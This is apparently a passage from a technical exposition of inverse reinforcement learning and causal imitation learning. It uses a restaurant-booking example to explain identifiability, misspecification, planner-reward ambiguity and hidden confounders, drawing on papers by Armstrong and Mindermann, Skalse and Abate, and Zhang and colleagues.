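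Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and others introduced in 2017, tries to separate reward from value using the data. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's transitions from an imitator's, and builds the classifier's score from a state-only reward plus a shaping term. Kang shows that even perfect training determines only $\ln\pi(a \mid s)$, the same information that Hotz and Miller get by counting. Separating the reward from the shaping term requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions and sufficiently connected states, which are assumptions about the world that training cannot enforce. The economists' anchor has the advantage that researchers must state and defend it.

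### How quickly the estimate improves

All of these results assume the policy is known, but a learner with a finite record has to estimate it. For the client whose mood never changes, the estimated difference in reward between the two dinners has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$ after $n$ evenings, where $p$ is the probability of a starred dinner. With $p=0.27$, this is 0.23 after 100 evenings and 0.023 after 10,000. The estimate becomes less precise as her choices get closer to those of an optimal demonstrator. If the true difference were 5 instead of 1, she would book a star only about once in 150 evenings, and the standard error after 10,000 evenings would be 0.12.

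Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study full sequential problems and model the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Their learner picks the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best possible entropy-regularised total. They prove that the gap between the resulting policy and the demonstrator's shrinks like $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, while earlier guarantees shrank only like $1/\sqrt n$. If no reward in the class explains the demonstrator exactly, the new guarantee applies to the distance from the best available approximation. In deterministic environments where some reward does explain the demonstrator, they show that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, up to logarithmic factors.

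With unlimited data, this learner chooses the same rewards as one that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. With limited data, the two still agree in deterministic environments but can differ in random ones, where chance transitions affect them differently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prefer their own version in random environments because its optimisation problem is convex, which guarantees that a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. Maximising the likelihood lacks this guarantee.

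Errors in the reward are measured by how much they change the demonstrator's behaviour. An error in the form of potential shaping does not change that behaviour, so it counts as zero. The learner can therefore have a tiny error by this measure and still make bad predictions for a new client.

### Choosing where to watch

Changing the environment is usually easier than collecting another demonstration. A robotics laboratory can easily swap a heavy object for a light one, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the demonstrator's next environment from a finite list. The aim is to find a reward whose optimal policy performs almost as well as the demonstrator's in every environment on the list.

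The learner first cycles through the whole list until it has a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it requests each demonstration in the environment expected to be most informative about the parts of the reward where its estimate is least certain. At the agency, a learner that had already observed the original client would request the stoic rather than the stubborn client, because the stubborn client is informative about the same things as the original.

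After $n$ rounds, the worst shortfall is at most of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The shortfall shrinks this fast because it depends on the square of the error in the reward, since a policy close to the best one performs almost as well. The rate does not depend on the number of environments on the list, but the guaranteed length of the first phase depends on both that number and the unknown reward. In the experiments of Villin and colleagues, a much shorter first phase was enough. Their learner found equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

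The guarantee assumes a known temperature and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If the learner uses the wrong temperature, the bound gains a term proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator looks under that value. For environments not on the list, the bound has the same rate plus a fixed error that more demonstrations cannot reduce, because some parts of the reward may affect behaviour in those environments but not in any listed one.

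## When the rule of choice or the demonstrator's information is unknown

A demonstrator books a client into a plain restaurant nine times in ten and a starred one otherwise, with no visible pattern. She may always mean to book a plain restaurant but sometimes tick the wrong box. She may want him to have a mixture. Or she may book a starred restaurant exactly when she hears on the phone that he is celebrating. All three explanations give a plain restaurant a probability of 9/10 every evening, so a longer record would not help the learner choose between them.

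Which explanation is correct affects what the learner should book. The table shows how often the client gets the right dinner if she is making slips and if she is responding to celebrations.

| Explanation | Demonstrator | Learner always books plain | Learner books plain 9 times in 10, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| She slips | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| She hears of celebrations | 100% | 90% | 82% |

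The 82% is $0.9^2+0.1^2$, the chance that a random booking matches the evening. If she wants a mixture, copying her frequencies gives the client what she intends, while always booking plain gives him no variety.

Even if a learner knows that the demonstrator follows the softmax rule, it needs her temperature $\lambda$ to recover the scale of her reward. Her log odds of choosing a plain dinner over a starred one are $\ln 9\approx2.2$, so a plain dinner is worth $2.2\lambda$ more to her. Villin and colleagues note that a demonstrator with a different temperature from the assumed one behaves exactly like one with the assumed temperature and a rescaled reward. The scale matters when the learner weighs her preference against something else. If she values dinners in dollars and a starred restaurant offers the agency a $5 discount, the agency should accept if her temperature is $1 and refuse if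 it is $10.

An experiment can determine the scale. Suppose a $3 bonus for each starred booking makes her choose the two dinners equally often. Then the difference in value is $3 and her temperature is about $1.40, provided she values the bonus at $3 and still follows the softmax rule.

### Splitting a policy into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a learner that knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly but does not know her rule of choice. They call this rule a planner. It maps a reward function to a policy, so it includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if the planner maps that reward function to her policy.

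Without assumptions about the planner, the demonstrator's behaviour rules out no reward, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also give a result by Tom Everitt and others that, whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss for any policy under any reward. For example, in a single choice between two dinners, each worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. If one dinner is worth 1 and the other −1, a learner that tosses a coin loses 1 on average, whichever dinner is better.

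The usual remedy for such results is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and its reward, and they give three pairs that are short but useless:

- a planner that ignores the reward and returns her policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else
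- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else

Given a program for the simplest compatible pair, a few more bits are enough to apply its planner to its reward, which produces her policy. Turning the policy into any of the three pairs takes a few bits more. All three are therefore close to the minimum length in any programming language that can express these operations briefly.

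The three pairs are for deterministic policies, but the argument also works for the nine-in-ten demonstrator. The first planner can return action probabilities. The second can become a softmax rule that considers only immediate reward, with the reward $\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)$.

Negating both the planner and the reward gives another false pair. A demonstrator who wants the client to be happy and is good at making him happy behaves just like one who wants him to be miserable and is equally bad at making him miserable. The program that describes the second demonstrator is only slightly longer than the one that describes the first.

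### Is the true pair really more complex?

Simplicity favours the useless pairs only if the true pair is also noticeably longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but present this as a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person must include the strength of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what counts as rational also differ between cultures and sometimes change when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that such an account contains many choices that the policy does not determine. They also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes.

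The true pair could still be the simplest despite these arguments. Her biases affect her bookings, so any program that reproduces her bookings must also reproduce the effects of those biases. If the shortest such program applies her real planner to her real reward, the useless pairs must contain that program and are slightly longer. The true pair contains more information than the policy, but this doesn't imply that it is longer. A short program that generates a long table of numbers also contains information that the table lacks, because it includes a way to produce the table.

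The argument also seems to prove too much. We can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in equally useless ways, for example by putting the whole history into the laws, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to physics. The comparison is weaker if nothing in a person's brain works like a reward function, because the shortest program for her behaviour might then not divide into a planner and a reward.

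The negated pair is harder to rule out because it predicts the same behaviour as the true pair for every client, so no amount of observation changes the ratio of their weights. If the learner halves the prior weight for each bit, and the negated pair takes ten more bits than the true pair, it gets 1/1,024 of the true pair's weight. If it takes only two more bits, it gets 1/4, which is a large risk when acting on the negated reward would make the client as miserable as possible.

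### What else the learner can use

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation alone cannot supply. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. A weak one would be that she takes the better action more often than the worse one in a choice as simple as this. This rules out the negated planner. If the learner also knows that she has no hidden information and doesn't want variety, it can conclude that plain dinners are better.

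Comparing her behaviour across tasks can distinguish between other explanations. If she follows the softmax rule and the difference in value doubles, her odds in favour of plain rise from 9 to 81, and she books a star only 1.2% of the time. If she ticks the wrong box because the form is confusing, she will still do so 10% of the time. But this helps only if the learner assumes her planner is the same across tasks. Otherwise the learner can attribute any difference in her behaviour to a different planner. Even if the planner is fixed, the comparison can't rule out the negated pair.

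Another approach is to learn the planner from people whose rewards are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does this implicitly, by training a model to predict rewards from behaviour that may be suboptimal in any way. This avoids assuming a particular planner, but someone has to supply the correct rewards for the training data, and new demonstrators have to make the same sorts of mistakes as the old ones.

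The learner can also ask questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes methods that ask people to compare pairs of trajectories, and presents a robot that explains in words the preferences it has inferred. The robot still assumes that demonstrations follow a softmax rule. Asking the demonstrator whether she meant to book a star could quickly reveal a slip, but her answer is also an action, so to use it the learner has to assume something about her honesty and her knowledge of her own reasons.

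### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

Most learners assume a rule of choice. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out when a learner with unlimited data can assume the wrong rule and still infer a usable reward. The weaker standard for "usable" requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward in the demonstrator's environment, and the stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

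One possible rule of choice is the Boltzmann rule, a softmax over the action values of an optimal policy. A Boltzmann demonstrator may choose a poor action now, but she values each action as if all her later choices will be optimal. An entropy-regularised demonstrator instead accounts for the randomness of her later choices, and her action values include a bonus for their entropy.

| Learner assumes | Demonstrator's actual rule | What the learner gets right |
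|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Boltzmann with another temperature | the ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann | any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | the optimal policies |
| Entropy-regularised | entropy-regularised with another temperature | the ranking of all policies |
| Optimal | any other rule | nothing guaranteed |

A wrong temperature is therefore harmless by either standard, but no other error preserves the full ranking under the two random rules. Suppose she books plain restaurants 90% of the time, hotels 7% and starred restaurants 3%, and she books hotels more often than starred restaurants only because their box is next to the one for plain restaurants. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule correctly infers that she likes plain restaurants best, but wrongly infers that she prefers hotels to starred restaurants. If the plain restaurants close,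 it may book the wrong replacement.

The two softmax rules can also rank actions differently. Suppose one restaurant gives the demonstrator a reward of 1, and another gives her 0.5 whichever of its ten desserts she chooses. If she is entropy-regularised with temperature 1 and does not discount, choosing a dessert at random adds $\ln10\approx2.3$ to the value of the second restaurant. She therefore chooses that restaurant 86% of the time, and a learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule wrongly infers that it gives her more reward.

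Mistakes about which options she had also matter. If the starred restaurants were full and the learner does not account for this, it will infer from her bookings that she prefers plain ones. Skalse and Abate credit Freedman, Shah and Dragan with showing that such errors can sometimes be catastrophic.

### Which small errors can do great harm

The 2022 paper also proves that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to an inferred reward with different optimal policies from the true reward, except that the discount factor doesn't matter where actions never affect the next state. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a tiny error can make a large difference in the worst case, although Skalse and Abate had earlier presumed that the difference would be small.

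One measure of the difference between two rewards removes the parts of each that don't affect how it ranks policies, such as potential shaping, and rescales what is left to length 1. The distance is half the length of the difference between the results, so it ranges from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible for the distance between the inferred and true rewards.

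A loan shows how this happens. The true reward of a plain dinner is 1 more than that of a starred one, and the true discount factor is 0.99, but the learner assumes 0.989. It infers a reward in which plain dinners are indeed worth 1 more, but each star also costs the demonstrator 2,000 tonight and returns 2,022.24 tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.989, the returned money is worth exactly 2,000, so the loan has no effect and the reward fits her bookings perfectly. At 0.99, the loan is worth about 2.02. A learner that uses the inferred reward with the correct discount factor will therefore always book stars. (The loan is a form of potential shaping in which the state records last night's booking.)

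Small errors in the estimated policy can do the same kind of damage. At temperature 1, a demonstrator who values plain dinners 0.01 more books them 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference books them 49.75% of the time. A slight error in the observed frequency can reverse the inferred preference. This does almost no harm if 0.01 is a trivial amount, but a learner that doesn't know the scale of her reward cannot tell whether it is.

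These are worst cases. A learner that preferred modest rewards would never have inferred the loan, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the class of rewards may avoid some of their negative results. But the class must still contain the true reward. They conclude that people should be cautious when using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what someone wants, and examine the learned reward carefully.

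### Inferring beliefs and patience along with preferences

Since a wrong discount factor can do so much damage, a learner might try to infer both the discount factor and the reward from behaviour. Behaviour in one unchanging environment isn't enough, because the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward that fits an entropy-regularised demonstrator's policy for any discount factor and any transition probabilities the learner assumes. The demonstrator's choices depend on the transition probabilities she believes in, so her bookings for one client reveal neither her patience nor her beliefs.

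A deadline helps, as it did when the discount factor was known. Suppose the client with two moods again leaves town on a known date, and her temperature is 1. Her bookings on the last evening show that a star lowers her reward by 1. Her bookings on the evening before show only that the product of her discount factor and $u$, the reward for a happy evening, is 1.6. She could have a discount factor of 0.8 and $u=2$, or a discount factor of 0.4 and $u=4$.

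One evening earlier, the patient and impatient demonstrators do behave differently. If the client is unhappy, the patient one books a star 51% of the time and the impatient one 48%. The learner would need about 1,000 such evenings for this difference to reach two standard errors. It also has to assume that the demonstrator's discount factor and reward stay the same as the deadline approaches.

A similar problem arises when the learner doesn't know what the demonstrator believes. On the evening before the last, a star raises an unhappy client's chance of cheering up by 0.5. A demonstrator who knows this and has $u=2$ books exactly as often as one who believes the increase is 0.25 and has $u=4$. But they need different advice, because with a discount factor of 0.8 a star is really worth $0.8\cdot0.5\cdot2=0.8$ to the first, which is less than it costs, and 1.6 to the second, which is more.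 The learner could ask the demonstrator how likely the client is to cheer up, or tell her the correct figure and see whether her bookings change.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe work from 2015 by Owain Evans and others that uses Bayesian inference to learn preferences and particular biases together. The biases include short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount short delays more steeply than long ones. A softmax learner treats mistakes as random, so it interprets a mistake that someone keeps repeating as a preference. The Bayesian learner avoids this error for the biases that its designers included.

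### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

If she books stars because of something the learner cannot see, the learner may still match her results by copying how often she books them. Suppose she books a star on one evening in ten because of her horoscope, which has nothing to do with what the client wants. A learner that books stars at random one time in ten then does as well as she does on average. But celebrations affect both her booking and what the client wants, so copying her frequencies lowers the share of right dinners from 100% to 82%.

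A learner that cannot hear the telephone cannot even tell from her frequencies which action is best for it. Suppose a plain dinner during a celebration costs the agency 100, while an unnecessary star costs 1. Always booking plain then costs 10 per evening on average, and copying her frequencies costs 9.09. The learner should always book stars, the action she takes least often, because that costs only 0.90.

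Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example from driving. A drone records the speeds and positions of cars but not their tail lights, which the drivers also use. In a simplified version with two possible actions, the driver always takes the right action, which depends on the tail light. In the drone's data, the driver appears to choose either action at random with equal probability, and a learner that copies this behavior is right half the time.

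They also give a test for when copying works. It uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the demonstrator's action. Any remaining connection between the action and the outcome comes from shared causes.
2. Look for a set of variables that the learner can see before acting and that removes this connection. Given their values, the action and the outcome must be independent.
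3. If there is such a set, copy how often the demonstrator takes each action for each combination of its values.

The set may be empty, as it is for the horoscope. If the learner sees everything the demonstrator bases her choice on, those variables always work. For celebrations, no set works unless the learner can see something like a calendar that lists them all. Zhang and colleagues prove that the test is exact. If it fails, no policy computed from the demonstrations matches the demonstrator's results in every situation the diagram allows.

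Using more information can make the copy worse. In another version of the driving example, the hidden light affects both the driver's action and the braking of a car to her left. The weather affects both that car's braking and the outcome. A learner that uses the other car's braking to predict the driver's action responds partly to the weather, although the driver did not. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, this learner's distribution of outcomes differed from the driver's by 0.29, compared with 0.002 for a learner that ignored the other car.

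Even when the test fails, the learner may be able to use the data to match the demonstrator's results another way. Suppose the dinner affects the reward only through whether the client leaves a tip, which the learner can see, and nothing hidden affects both the tip and the reward. If plain dinners lead to a tip 80% of the time and starred ones 40%, and the demonstrator gets a tip 70% of the time, the learner can match her by booking plain dinners on 75% of evenings, however often she books them herself. To do this, it has to know how often each dinner would lead to a tip if booked regardless of the circumstances, which the raw record may not show. Zhang and colleagues calculate this using another observed step between the action and the result. In one of their examples, the demonstrator takes the more common action 82% of the time and also succeeds 82% of the time. A learner that copied her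 frequencies would succeed about 70% of the time, but one that always took the more common action would match her success rate.

### Several decisions and other kinds of hidden information

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the extension of the test to a sequence of decisions by Kumor and others (2021). Each decision that can affect the outcome needs its own set of visible variables. In the paper's example of a simulated ant in a maze, the test keeps the ant's position, joint angles and velocities but excludes its compass. When the ant's orientation is hidden, exact imitation is no longer guaranteed, but a policy based on the remaining variables can still approximate the expert.

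Mistakes at one decision can carry over to the next. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the imitator's second action cannot make up for an error in its first, because the imitator does not see the variable that would reveal the error. The paper also shows that the condition for imitation can hold when the standard condition for predicting a policy's effects from recorded data does not, and vice versa.

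Knowing more about the causes can help. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) considers influences that disappear in some contexts. For example, if celebrations mattered only at weekends, the learner could safely copy the demonstrator's weekday bookings, even though the general diagram would still show an arrow from celebrations to the outcome.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates information that only the demonstrator sees from noise that neither she nor the learner sees. Such noise can affect both her actions and the situations that follow, so the learner may mistake its effects for her responses to those situations. The method uses earlier parts of each demonstration as instruments, which are variables that help predict the current situation but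 are unrelated to the current noise. The learner can then estimate how she responds to the situation itself. The method outperformed earlier causal methods in tests that included simulated robots, and the paper gives an upper bound on how far the method's results can fall short of the demonstrator's.

The method works from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that some other approaches to hidden information let the learner ask the demonstrator for more during training.
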